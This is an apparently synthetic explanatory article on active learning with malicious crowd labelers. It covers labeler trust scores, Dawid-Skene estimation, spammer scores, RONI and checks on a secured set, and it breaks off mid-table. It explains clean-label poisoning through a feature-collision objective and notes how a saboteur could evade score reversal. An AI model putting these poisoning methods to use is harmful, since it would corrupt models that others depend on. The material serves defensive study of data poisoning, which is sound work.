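# Active learning with malicious labelers: scoring labelers and checking models on a secured set

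## How active learning works and how a labeler can harm it

Active learning is a method of training a machine-learning model in rounds, with an algorithm choosing which items people should label in each round. People use it because labels usually cost far more than raw data. A hospital may have a million scans but only enough money for a radiologist to read two thousand, so it matters which ones she reads. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) lists malware detection, waste sorting and medical imaging among the uses of active learning.

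Traditional active learning, as Herde and colleagues describe it, assumes a single labeler who is always available and always right. Few projects have one. Many buy labels from crowds of strangers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and a stranger may be careless, badly informed or hostile. (A labeler here is anyone who supplies labels; the literature also uses annotator, worker and oracle.)

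### One round of active learning

A project starts with a pool of unlabeled items and a labeling budget, which is the number of labels, or the money for labels, that it may spend. *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) describes a version in which the project draws a first batch from the pool at random, has people label it, and trains a first model. In each later round, an algorithm picks some of the remaining items by a rule called the query strategy, and labelers label them. The project then retrains the model on all the labels collected so far and decides whether to continue. Lin and colleagues give three possible grounds for stopping: the model has reached the desired accuracy, the budget has run out, or an image must be altered a lot before the model misclassifies it.

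The query strategy is where the methods differ. Uncertainty strategies pick the items on which the current model's prediction is least clear, and there are several ways to measure that. Suppose a model gives one image probabilities of 0.50 for airplane, 0.45 for frog and 0.05 for truck, and gives another image 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. By least confidence, which looks only at the top probability, the two images tie. By margin, the gap between the top two probabilities, the first image is more uncertain (0.05 against 0.25). By entropy,

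$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which takes in all the classes, the second is more uncertain (about 1.04 against 0.86, using natural logarithms). All three measures favor items near the decision boundary, the line in the space of possible items where the model's prediction flips from one class to another.

Diversity strategies instead pick items unlike those already labeled. A related family picks typical items, each of which can represent a group of similar ones. The better approach depends on the labeling budget. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) reports from earlier work that uncertainty strategies do well with hundreds of labels per class and typicality strategies with only a few, and that a strategy used at the wrong budget can do worse than picking at random.

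Random selection is therefore the baseline that any query strategy has to beat, and the gain over it can be small. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared margin-based selection with random selection on three small tabular classification tasks with error-free labels. Averaged over budgets from 20 to 120 labels, margin-based selection raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) by between 1.09 and 1.77 percentage points, a gain small enough that bad labels could erase it.

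### Kinds of bad labeler

A benign labeler tries to answer correctly but sometimes errs. The errors may be random or biased towards a class. Herde and colleagues give the example of someone reading handwritten digits who recognizes a 1 nine times in ten but a 7 only seven times in ten. They add that errors can depend on the particular item, since some 7s look like 2s, and that a labeler can improve with practice or get worse with fatigue.

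Other labelers make no effort. Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, call people spammers if they assign labels at random, for instance without looking at the item. Some spammers click arbitrarily, and others give the same answer every time. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that the second kind is easier to catch in practice, but that most real spammers give answers distributed much like those of good labelers.

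Finally, a malicious labeler gives wrong labels on purpose to damage or steer the model. The most important attack here is malicious mislabeling, in which the attacker consistently labels items of one class as another.

A confusion matrix shows the differences concretely. It is a table that gives, for each true class, how often a labeler answers each class. With two classes, two numbers determine the whole table. The figures below are illustrative.

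| Labeler | Airplanes called frogs | Frogs called airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 5% | 5% |
| Biased towards "frog" | 20% | 2% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "frog" | 100% | 0% |
| Relabels airplanes as frogs on purpose | 100% | 0% |

In a two-class task with airplanes and frogs, the lazy labeler who always answers "frog" and the attacker who relabels airplanes as frogs have the same confusion matrix. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) defines a spammer as someone whose answers do not depend on the true class, so this attacker also fits the definition. With ten classes, the two labelers differ because the lazy one also labels trucks and horses as frogs, while the attacker labels them correctly. In experiments with only two classes, including those of Lin and colleagues, the answers alone are not enough to distinguish sabotage from laziness.

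### Two models of error

Lin and colleagues model a benign labeler as someone who errs with a fixed probability $p$ and, when erring, is equally likely to choose any of the wrong classes. With $K$ classes and true class $c$,

$$P(\text{answer } k \mid c) = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } k = c,\\ p/(K-1) & \text{if } k \neq c. \end{cases}$$

The malicious labeler follows a fixed rule instead. For a target class $A$ and a chosen wrong class $B$,

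$$P(\text{answer } B \mid A) = 1.$$

Lin and colleagues specify only what the attacker does with the target class. Presumably the attacker labels everything else honestly, which would also make the attack harder to notice.

These two kinds of error do quite different things to a model, and a short calculation shows why. Take two classes, and consider images so blurry that a fraction $\eta$ of those that look alike are really airplanes. A model that fits its labels well will predict "airplane" for such images when more than half of their labels are "airplane". If every labeler errs at random with probability $p$, that share is

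$$\eta(1-p) + (1-\eta)p,$$

which is above one half exactly when $\eta$ is, for any $p$ below one half. Random error makes the labels noisier, but given enough of them the boundary stays where it was. Now suppose the other labelers make no mistakes, and a share $m$ of the labels comes from someone who calls every airplane a frog. The share of "airplane" labels falls to $\eta(1-m)$, and the model predicts "airplane" only when

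$$\eta > \frac{1}{2(1-m)}.$$

With one such labeler in eleven, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.55, which is inside the airplane region. Collecting more labels from the same crowd will not move it back.

This fits earlier experiments by Fard and others. Lin and colleagues report that in those experiments, deep networks tolerated a small amount of uniform mislabeling, but biased mislabeling severely reduced accuracy on the target class and had little effect on the other classes.

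The uniform model probably makes honest labelers look more accurate than they are, though. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) collected confusion matrices from real crowd workers and found that their errors were neither uniform nor symmetric. It warns that simulations with uniform error can give over-optimistic results. If an honest crowd often mistakes one species of bird for another, its labels will look a little like those of a crowd that includes a saboteur.

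### Attacks through the items

An attacker can also leave the labels alone and tamper with the items. Data poisoning covers both routes: it is any tampering with training items or labels meant to change the trained model. In the version that Lin and colleagues study, the attacker slips altered images into the pool and waits for the query strategy to pick them. The attacker starts from a base image $b$, say a frog, and a target image $t$, say a particular airplane that the model should get wrong. The poison is the image $x$ that minimizes

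$$\lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps the poison looking like the frog. The first pulls it towards the airplane in the network's internal representation. A labeler sees a frog and answers "frog", and once the model has trained on that label it is more likely to classify the target airplane as a frog too.

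This is called clean-label poisoning because the labels look correct to an honest labeler. Judging labelers cannot expose it, since nobody has mislabeled anything. It is harder to carry out than malicious labeling because the attacker needs access to the pool and knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, while a malicious labeler only has to be hired.

Lin and colleagues argue that uncertainty strategies increase the harm from poisoning, because poisoned items usually lie near the decision boundary, where these strategies select items to label. They base this claim on earlier studies. Their own experiments do not test it, because they compare a diversity-based method with random selection.

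### Why a bad label does more harm here

Wrong labels can do more harm in active learning partly because it is meant to work with small training sets. A hundred wrong labels are 0.2 percent of a training set of fifty thousand but 10 percent of a set of one thousand. Shafir and colleagues point out a particular problem with strategies that look for typical items. If the one labeled item in a neighborhood has the wrong label, the strategy still counts the neighborhood as covered and uses its remaining queries elsewhere.

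The items queried near the boundary are often hard for people as well as models. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired crowd workers to label three sets of texts. Their counts imply that the workers correctly labeled about 66, 67 and 50 percent of the items picked by entropy, compared with 71, 72 and 57 percent of items picked at random. On the news articles, entropy selection also led to models that performed poorly.

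Errors near the boundary could do extra harm because they are more frequent, because each one does more damage, or both. Uy tested the two explanations separately by adding simulated errors that became more likely as items got harder. On one of three datasets, a breast cancer set, these errors cut the advantage over random selection by more than evenly spread errors did, at six of eight noise rates. They did not on the other two. The average advantage did not fall below zero at any noise rate up to 30 percent. Uy then compared the hard-item errors with random errors, matched so that the learner ended up with about the same number of wrong labels. There was no reliable sign that errors on hard items did extra harm, and on one dataset they did slightly less harm than random errors.

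The case for "more frequent" is therefore reasonable, though it varies with the data, and the case for "more damaging" is weak. These results may not carry over to attacks, because Uy used simple logistic regression, began every run with twenty labels known to be correct, and simulated honest difficulty rather than malice. A malicious labeler does not need hard items to give wrong answers, but items near the boundary make the malice easier to hide, because a wrong answer on a blurry image looks like an honest mistake.

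The reason that seems to me hardest to dismiss is that early labels decide which questions come later.

Suppose a hundred images are ordered along a line, with airplanes up to position 60 and frogs after it, and an algorithm looks for the dividing point by repeatedly querying the middle of the range still in doubt. It starts at 50. That image is an airplane, but a malicious labeler answers "frog". The algorithm now places the dividing point below 50 and queries 25, 37, 44 and so on. Honest labelers answer these queries correctly, and each correct answer moves the estimate back up towards 50, where it stops. Because of one false answer, the algorithm classes the eleven airplanes at positions 50 to 60 as frogs, and it never queries the images above 50 that would have exposed the error.

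Real systems that retrain on all their labels are less brittle than this, but they face the same kind of danger. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) warn in *Corruption Robust Active Learning* that a learner that gathers data adaptively can settle on a wrong answer, choose its later queries based on it, and never recover, even if the attacker stops.

Passive learning, in which the project chooses items to label without regard to what the model has learned so far, is less vulnerable to false labels. If labelers had gone through all hundred images, the lie at position 50 would have been among dozens of honest answers, and the best-fitting dividing point would still have been 60. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the damage fades as long as the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the total. If a saboteur keeps supplying one label in eleven, this condition fails, and passive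 learning does not prevent the threshold shift calculated above.

### Five answers

Researchers have responded in five ways. The first is to give each labeler a trust score, a running estimate of how far to rely on that person's answers. The second is to check each retrained model on a secured set of labeled items kept from labelers and attackers, and to treat a fall in accuracy as a sign that something is wrong with the newest labels. The third, used by Lin and colleagues, combines the first two. When accuracy falls, the new items go to other labelers, whose answers can lower the original labeler's score. The fourth is to spend the money on relabeling instead, buying more labels for items that already have one and using all the answers for an item to decide its label. The fifth, used by Chen and colleagues, is to use a learner built to reach an accurate model despite a limited amount of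 corruption.

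## Scoring labelers by their answers

Scoring labelers is useful because one bad labeler can supply many wrong labels. Suppose ten people have each labeled 300 images, spread evenly over ten classes, and one of them has called every airplane a frog. He has supplied about 30 wrong labels, 1 percent of the 3,000. If the project's staff don't know who supplied them, they might have to recheck the whole set to be sure of finding them. If they suspect the right person, they only have to recheck the roughly 60 images he called frogs, half of which really are frogs. They can also stop asking him for labels. In active learning this may be the larger benefit, because his answers would otherwise influence which images people label in every later round.

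A defense that works item by item has to catch each of a malicious labeler's wrong labels separately, and the project keeps paying him. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, give that expense as one reason to detect people who answer at random. These people also lower the accuracy of the final labels.

To score labelers, a project needs something to compare their answers with. It can use items with known answers or the answers of other labelers.

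### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer that the project mixes in with the ordinary ones. Raykar and Yu report that CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing company, evaluated its workers with gold questions.

The results turn into a trust score most naturally through a Beta distribution. The project treats the labeler's accuracy $\theta$ as unknown and describes its beliefs about it by a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ act like counts of right and wrong answers, so after $r$ right answers and $w$ wrong ones the update is plain addition:

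$$\text{Beta}(a,b) \rightarrow \text{Beta}(a+r,\; b+w), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a+r}{a+b+r+w}.$$

If a project starts every new labeler at Beta(8, 2), as if they had already given eight right answers and two wrong ones, their trust score is the mean, 0.80. A labeler who then gets 3 of 5 gold questions right moves to Beta(11, 4) and a score of 0.73. One who gets 12 of 20 right, also 60 percent, moves to Beta(20, 10) and a score of 0.67. The standard deviation is 0.11 for the first labeler and 0.08 for the second, so the project can be somewhat surer of the lower score. A generous starting point protects honest labelers who make early mistakes, but it also gives saboteurs trust they haven't earned.

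Someone trustworthy has to label gold questions first, and each one uses up an answer that could have gone to a new item. Gold questions also stop being useful if labelers can recognize them.

### Scoring without known answers

The classic way to compare labelers with one another comes from Dawid and Skene (1979). Neither the true labels nor the labelers' error rates are known, so the method starts with a guess at the labels and uses it to estimate how often each person makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those rates to work out the most likely true labels, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation maximization.

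Raykar and Yu set out the two-class version. For labeler $j$, let $\alpha_j$ be the probability of answering "airplane" when the image is an airplane, and $\beta_j$ the probability of answering "frog" when it is a frog. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if labeler $j$ called image $i$ an airplane and 0 otherwise, and let $\mu_i$ be the current estimate of the probability that image $i$ is an airplane. At the start, $\mu_i$ is simply the share of labelers who said so. The first calculation estimates the labelers:

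$$\alpha_j = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i\, y_{ij}}{\sum_i \mu_i}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)(1-y_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)}.$$

The second uses Bayes' rule to estimate the labels again:

$$\mu_i = \frac{p\,a_i}{p\,a_i + (1-p)\,b_i}.$$

Here $p$ is the average of the old $\mu_i$, $a_i$ is the probability of all the labelers' answers to image $i$ if it is an airplane, and $b_i$ is the probability of those same answers if it is a frog. The method computes $a_i$ and $b_i$ by multiplying the probabilities of each labeler's answer, which assumes that labelers err independently.

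Here is an invented example with six images and four labelers. Ben and Cal each make one honest mistake. Dan calls every airplane a frog. The method has no access to the column of true classes.

| Image | True class | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dan | $\mu$ at start | $\mu$ after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane | frog | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 2 | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane | frog | 0.75 | 0.96 |
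| 3 | airplane | airplane | airplane | frog | frog | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 | frog | frog | frog | frog | frog | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | frog | frog | frog | frog | frog | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | frog | frog | airplane | frog | frog | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The starting values add up to 2.25 airplanes out of six images, so $p$ is 0.375. Ana answered "airplane" on images 1 to 3, which account for 2.00 of the 2.25, so her $\alpha$ is 0.89. Her "frog" answers account for 2.75 of the remaining 3.75, so her $\beta$ is 0.73. The same calculations give Ben 1.00 and 0.53, Cal 0.67 and 0.87, and Dan 0 and 1.

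The vote on image 3 was tied. If the image is an airplane, the probability of the four answers is $0.89 \times 1.00 \times 0.33 \times 1.00$, or about 0.30. If it is a frog, the probability is $0.27 \times 0.47 \times 0.87 \times 1.00$, or about 0.11. Weighting these by $p$ and $1-p$ gives a probability of 0.62 for "airplane", and a second round raises that to 0.78. Dan's factor is 1.00 in both products, so his answer no longer affects the result, and the project did not have to identify him as malicious to achieve this.

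The example works because all four people labeled all six images. To save money, an active learning project may buy only one label per item, which leaves no disagreements to learn from. Lin and colleagues get overlapping answers by relabeling items only after accuracy drops.

A deeper problem is that answers alone cannot determine which of two opposite labelings is correct. If we swap the two class names throughout any solution, and replace each $\alpha_j$ with $1-\beta_j$ and each $\beta_j$ with $1-\alpha_j$, the observed answers are exactly as probable as before. Only the starting guess, a majority vote, favors one solution over the other. If most labelers invert their answers, the method will probably settle on the reversed labels and give the honest minority bad scores.

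*Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, 2018) tested majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three other methods with simulated labelers on a chess dataset of 3,196 items. As the share of bad labelers grew, accuracy at some point dropped steeply. In the paper's own framework, experts label a small random sample and every labeler is scored on it, so the drop comes only at a higher share of bad labelers. A few known answers are enough to tell whether labelers are mostly right or mostly wrong, provided that the sample represents the rest of the data. Tian, Zhou and Zhu also combine crowd answers with known ones, but choose which items to verify by a rule meant to reduce error.

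Another way to score labelers without known answers is to measure how well everyone else's answers predict theirs. In *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016) fitted a model to each item's features and labels, then penalized labelers whose answers were improbable under the model given the other people's answers. They tested this on 75 mammograms that three doctors had read and on 1,057 passages from medical records, adding up to nine simulated adversaries who flipped the true label with a set probability. The honest labelers' scores stayed fairly constant as adversaries joined. Adversaries who flipped half of their answers got the worst scores. Those who flipped every answer scored about as well as those who flipped none, because their answers were just as predictable.

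### Why one accuracy figure misleads

That result looks odd only if a trust score is meant to measure accuracy. Accuracy can fail to reveal even a lazy labeler. If 95 percent of the images are frogs, someone who answers "frog" without looking is 95 percent accurate.

Raykar and Yu's spammer score avoids this. For two classes it is

$$S = (\alpha + \beta - 1)^2.$$

A labeler whose answers do not depend on the true class has $\alpha = 1-\beta$, so the score is 0 whatever the mix of images. A perfect labeler scores 1, and so does one who inverts every answer, since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are then both 0. Once the project knows that a labeler does this, it can reverse the answers and use them. Dawid and Skene's method does this automatically. If a labeler's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both low, an answer of "frog" raises the estimated probability of an airplane.

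Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi build the same idea into a score based on the expert-labeled sample. If a labeler gets a fraction $q$ of that sample right, the score is

$$(2q-1)\,\bigl(1-H(q)\bigr),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $q$. Using logarithms to base 2, someone who is right 90 percent of the time gets 0.42, someone who is right 10 percent of the time gets −0.42, and a coin flipper gets 0. The size of the score sets how much weight the labeler's answers receive, and a negative sign reverses them. A saboteur who understood this would do better to answer at random, which leaves the project with nothing to reverse.

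Reversal does not work on Dan. In the two-class example his $\alpha$ is 0 and his $\beta$ is 1, so the spammer score rates him as uninformative, like anyone who always gives the same answer. That rating is fair, and a project that acts on it will drop him.

With ten classes, a malicious labeler can be as accurate as an honest one. Suppose the classes are equally common and Dan labels everything correctly except airplanes, which he calls frogs. He is 90 percent accurate, the same as an honest worker who mislabels one image in ten. The difference shows in the confusion matrix, where nine of Dan's rows have no errors and the airplane row has 100 percent under "frog".

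One might hope that the spammer score would pick this up. Its version for $C$ classes compares every pair of rows:

$$S = \frac{1}{C(C-1)} \sum_{c<c'} \sum_k (\alpha_{ck} - \alpha_{c'k})^2,$$

where $\alpha_{ck}$ is the probability of answering $k$ when the true class is $c$. Dan's rows for airplanes and frogs are identical, so that pair adds nothing. Each of the other 44 pairs adds 2, and his score is 88/90, or 0.98. An honest worker with 90 percent accuracy and evenly spread errors scores only 0.79. The score therefore ranks the saboteur above the honest worker. The figures below follow from the two formulas, with classes equally common.

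| Labeler | Classes | Accuracy | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs evenly on one image in ten | 2 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Always answers "frog" | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| Calls airplanes frogs, otherwise correct | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| Inverts every answer | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| Errs evenly on one image in ten | 10 | 90% | 0.79 |
| Always answers "frog" | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| Calls airplanes frogs, otherwise correct | 10 | 90% | 0.98 |

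The formula is right to give Dan a high score, because it measures how much a person's answers reveal to someone who already knows that person's confusion matrix. When Dan answers "truck", the item is always a truck, and when he answers "frog", it belongs to one of two classes. Raykar and Yu designed the score to find people who answer at random. They deliberately left out biased and malicious labelers, reasoning that methods like Dawid and Skene's can correct for them. Their own algorithm estimates from the data how strongly each labeler resembles a spammer, removes the worst, and estimates the labels again from those who remain. It would be a mistake to use the score to choose whose labels to take at face value.

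The remedy is to score each row separately, for example with one Beta distribution per class. This takes many gold questions. If a labeler answers 20 drawn at random from ten classes, there is a 12 percent chance that none of them is an airplane. Suppose the project instead uses three per class, 30 in all, and raises an alarm when someone misses all three in a class. An honest labeler who is right 90 percent of the time has a one in a thousand chance of missing all three in a given class. But 20 honest labelers have 200 rows between them, so there is still about an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Hard classes raise that chance. The honest digit reader who recognizes only 70 percent of 7s would miss all three about 3 percent of the time. Comparing Dan's airplane row with other people's airplane rows would help, since a confusion that everyone shares probably comes from the images.

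The rows can be estimated without giving labelers any gold questions. *End-to-End Learning from Noisy Crowd to Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Younesian, Hong and colleagues, 2020) trains a separate neural network on each labeler's answers and runs it on a small trusted set. The network's average prediction for the airplanes in that set estimates the labeler's airplane row. The labeler can't recognize the test because he never sees it, but he must have supplied enough labels to train a network. But the method then selects the best labeler by averaging the correct-answer rates over all classes, so Dan would again score 90 percent even if his matrix were estimated perfectly.

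### Choosing the labeler and the item together

In active learning, a trust score can also determine who answers next. Herde and colleagues define the general problem as deciding which labeler should answer which question and when, and they compare about 60 strategies for real projects. Sending every question to the labeler with the best record would produce good labels now but no information about the other labelers.

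*Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2009) estimates a confidence interval for each labeler's accuracy and keeps the labelers whose upper limit is above a threshold. A labeler can therefore qualify with a good record or with hardly any record. To reach a given accuracy on datasets such as one for classifying mushrooms, the method needed less than half as many queries as asking every labeler, and less than a third as many as picking labelers at random.

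The source code of scikit-activeml, a Python library for active learning, shows one way to implement this method. The code picks the items on which the model is least confident, treats the majority answer as the truth, and calculates how often each labeler has agreed with it. A labeler qualifies for the next question if the upper limit of their agreement interval reaches a threshold, which is set relative to the highest upper limit. Suppose one labeler has agreed on 18 of 20 items, another on 10 of 20, and a newcomer on 2 of 2. At the default settings, their upper limits are about 1.02, 0.72 and 1.44 (the code does not cap them at 1), so only the newcomer gets the next question. If the newcomer keeps agreeing with the majority, their interval narrows, and after two more answers the first labeler qualifies again but the second still does not.

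The majority vote is the weak point against attackers, because a dishonest majority would earn the high scores. Also, when only one person has answered an item, the code treats that answer as the majority and counts it as correct. In the example, the newcomer gains credit for two answers that nobody checked.

Labelers can also be accurate on different kinds of items. *Active Learning from Crowds* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2011) lets each labeler's accuracy vary with the features of the item. It fits a classifier and all the labelers' accuracies together by expectation maximization, so a labeler's answer can be compared with the classifier's prediction even when few people have labeled the item. The method then looks for an item that is close to the decision boundary and that some labeler is likely to label correctly, and sends it to that labeler.

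They tested the method on 1,000 sentences from scientific texts, each labeled by five people, using 300 sentences to start, 300 as the pool and 400 for testing. The full method was the most accurate throughout, followed by the same model with random item selection, then majority voting with active selection. Accuracy was compared by selection step, and the majority-vote versions used all the labelers at each step, so the full method probably saved more labels than the curves suggest. On three further datasets, they simulated five labelers, each perfect on one cluster of items and wrong 35 percent of the time elsewhere, and the full method again did best.

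None of those labelers was malicious, but a smaller demonstration by Yan and colleagues suggests a security risk. They simulated three labelers of galaxy data, each fairly accurate in one region. After 600 rounds, the method had queried only the two labelers whose regions were closer to the decision boundary. This is efficient if both are honest, but if one is malicious, the method lets that labeler label the items that most influence the model.

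*Active Learning from Multiple Knowledge Sources*, a follow-up by Yan, Fung and colleagues, did add bad labelers. Its method chooses the pair of item and labeler whose answer should remove the most uncertainty about the item's true class. For an item that is equally likely to be either of two classes, a labeler who is right 90 percent of the time removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty, as does one who is wrong 90 percent of the time, while one who guesses at random removes none. This criterion can therefore use a labeler known to invert answers, whereas the interval method would exclude one.

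In the test, two of the five labelers flipped answers with probabilities from 10 to 40 percent. The method sent those two fewer queries than a baseline that ignored differences between labelers, and its accuracy fell less. Accuracy fell slowly even when all five flipped answers. But randomly flipping at most 40 percent of answers looks more like carelessness than sabotage. The flips also applied only to the pool, so the 300 starting sentences gave the model reliable initial estimates of all five labelers.

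It is hard to decide how much to rely on the labeler with the highest estimated skill. Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2018), in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability*, send that labeler the most uncertain item. They simulated 8 good labelers and 16 bad ones on 750 tasks, a third of them hard. Good labelers were right on 95 percent of the hard tasks and bad ones on 54 percent, and everyone got the easy tasks right. The method reached almost 100 percent accuracy with about 3,300 labels. Going through the tasks in order with random labelers took about 5,500 labels to come close, and pairing tasks and labelers at random had reached only 94 percent by then. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the labeler with the highest estimate may not be the best, and that the others may never get another chance to show their skill. They therefore also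 tried choosing labelers in proportion to estimated skill, and choosing at random some of the time. Either would limit the damage from a labeler who earned a high score and then turned dishonest, but would send more questions to weak labelers.

In later work, Long, Hua and Kapoor (2013) estimate the overall noise in the crowd separately from each person's expertise, and use both in a probabilistic classifier that also guides the choice of items and labelers. Gao and Saar-Tsechansky (2021), in *Cost-Accuracy Aware Adaptive Labeling for Active Learning*, consider labelers who differ in both price and accuracy.

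*Adversarial Active Learning in the Presence of Weak and Malicious Oracles* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) is the most direct attempt to deal with hostile crowds. In its setting, weak and malicious labelers together outnumber the honest ones, and the malicious ones may lie strategically. Its technique models the labelers and the data together. On real datasets, even when no labeler was honest, it beat majority voting and GLAD, an established method that jointly estimates labelers' skill and items' difficulty. When only a third of the labelers were honest, it was as effective as an ideal learner that always receives correct labels.

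The one-third figure is more impressive if the other two thirds of labelers invert their answers than if they guess at random. Suppose nine labelers, three of them honest, label a two-class item. If the other six guess at random, the correct answer gets six votes on average, and a simple majority will usually find it. If the six invert their answers, the correct answer always gets three votes. A method that relied on the answers alone would then face the same symmetry that makes Dawid and Skene's method fail, and could not identify the larger group as the dishonest one. Zhou and colleagues' learner also has an existing training set, which it queries labelers to expand. The starting labels can indicate which group to believe, as long as they did not come from the same crowd.

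## Checking each retrained model on a secured set

A project can also measure how labels affect the model, without scoring the labelers. After each round, it runs a performance check that compares the retrained model's accuracy with an earlier model's on the secured set (the labeled items withheld from labelers and attackers). If accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance threshold, say 2 percentage points, the staff examine the newest labels.

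Scoring labelers takes gold questions, overlapping answers, or enough answers from each person to fit a model. The performance check needs none of these, so it works even when labelers are anonymous, one attacker runs ten accounts, or each item has a single label. It also works when most labelers are dishonest. If most of them invert their answers, a two-class model trained on the majority's labels will get almost everything in the secured set wrong.

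The check also measures damage to the model, whereas a trust score only counts wrong answers. Some wrong answers barely change the model, while others lead it to query the wrong items in later rounds. The check can also expose altered items that honest labelers labeled correctly, but only if those items lower overall accuracy, which a targeted attack may avoid.

### Testing one item at a time

An early version of the idea comes from spam filtering. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labeled mail how strongly each word suggests spam. The attacker sends messages that contain a whole dictionary of words. The messages are correctly labeled as spam, and the filter learns from them to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When messages built from 90,000 common Usenet words made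 up 1 percent of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate messages.

Their defense, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter trains on it. It draws 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the existing mail, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the candidate, and counts how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong. It does this for five draws and rejects the candidate if the average increase in errors is large.

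Nelson and colleagues tried this on 105 dictionary messages and 120 ordinary spam messages. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter recognized by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cutoff between the two figures separates the groups. This is possible because the training sample is tiny, and one message in 21 can change a filter visibly when one in 10,000 usually can't. The small sample also makes the test noisy. About 25 of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so a harmless message could make the filter miss up to about a sixth of them.

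Nelson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and the attack was easy to spot. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Learning* that a message containing a dictionary looks abnormal even among spam, so an ordinary anomaly detector could have caught it.

RONI failed against a subtler attack, which aims to get a particular future message misclassified. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the spam folder sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use. In the experiments, attackers who guessed 30 percent of the target message's words changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the targets. RONI could not distinguish the attack messages from ordinary spam, because they affect a future message and the validation sample may contain nothing like it.

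### Testing everything from one source

A single wrong label usually does too little damage to measure, and testing thousands of labels one by one takes thousands of training runs. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen et al., 2017) therefore tests data in groups that share a provenance, meaning a recorded origin such as a sensor or a user account. For each group, the method trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on all of it except that group. If the second model is more accurate on a trusted set, the method discards the group. In active learning, the natural group is everything that one labeler has labeled. Grouping this way again requires knowing who gave each label, but still doesn't require more than one label per example.

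Baracaldo and colleagues simulated ten honest devices and two malicious ones, which supplied 200 of 1,000 training points. The poison cut accuracy by about 20 percent. The defense needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defense, and with 280 it came close to a model trained only on honest data. A refined version of RONI did poorly at every trusted set size they tried. In a second attack, on a classifier of handwritten 4s and 0s, 90 trusted points were enough for a large improvement.

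They also describe a variant for projects with no trusted data. It splits the data into a training half and an evaluation half, and tests a source by removing its data from both. In a small simulation, removing the poison from only the training half moved the decision boundary much closer to its true position, but measured accuracy fell from 82 to 78 percent because the poisoned points left in the evaluation half counted as errors. Removing the poison from both halves raised measured accuracy to 93 percent.

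The defense sometimes lowered accuracy under attack. With 50 points per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, accuracy was 83.4 percent with the defense and 85.8 percent without it. Baracaldo and colleagues warn of very damaging false positives, and their rule makes false positives likely because it has no tolerance for small differences in accuracy. If an honest group makes no difference to the model's true accuracy, the model without it will still score higher by chance almost half the time.

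### Where to put the threshold

How much tolerance a check needs depends on how much measured accuracy varies by luck. Suppose the secured set has 500 items and two successive models are equally accurate in truth. They won't be right on exactly the same items. Say that on 6 percent of items, or 30, one model is right and the other wrong. Each of the 30 is equally likely to favor either model, so the measured difference behaves like the result of 30 coin tosses. If $d$ is the share of items on which the models differ in this way and $n$ is the size of the set, the standard deviation of the difference is

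$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06}{500}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 percentage points. A threshold of 2 points is 1.83 standard deviations away, and by the normal approximation a harmless batch exceeds it about 3 percent of the time. (The exact figure is slightly higher or lower, depending on whether a drop of exactly ten items counts.) Over 20 rounds, treated as independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one half.

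Testing both models on the same items makes false alarms much less likely. If each model were tested on its own 500 items and had an accuracy of 90 percent, the difference between their measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the false alarm rate would be about 15 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other sets and thresholds. The last column gives the chance of missing a batch that lowers true accuracy by 3 points, again assuming the models differ on 6 percent of items.

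| Secured items | Threshold (points) | False alarm in one round | At least one in 20 rounds | Misses a 3-point drop |
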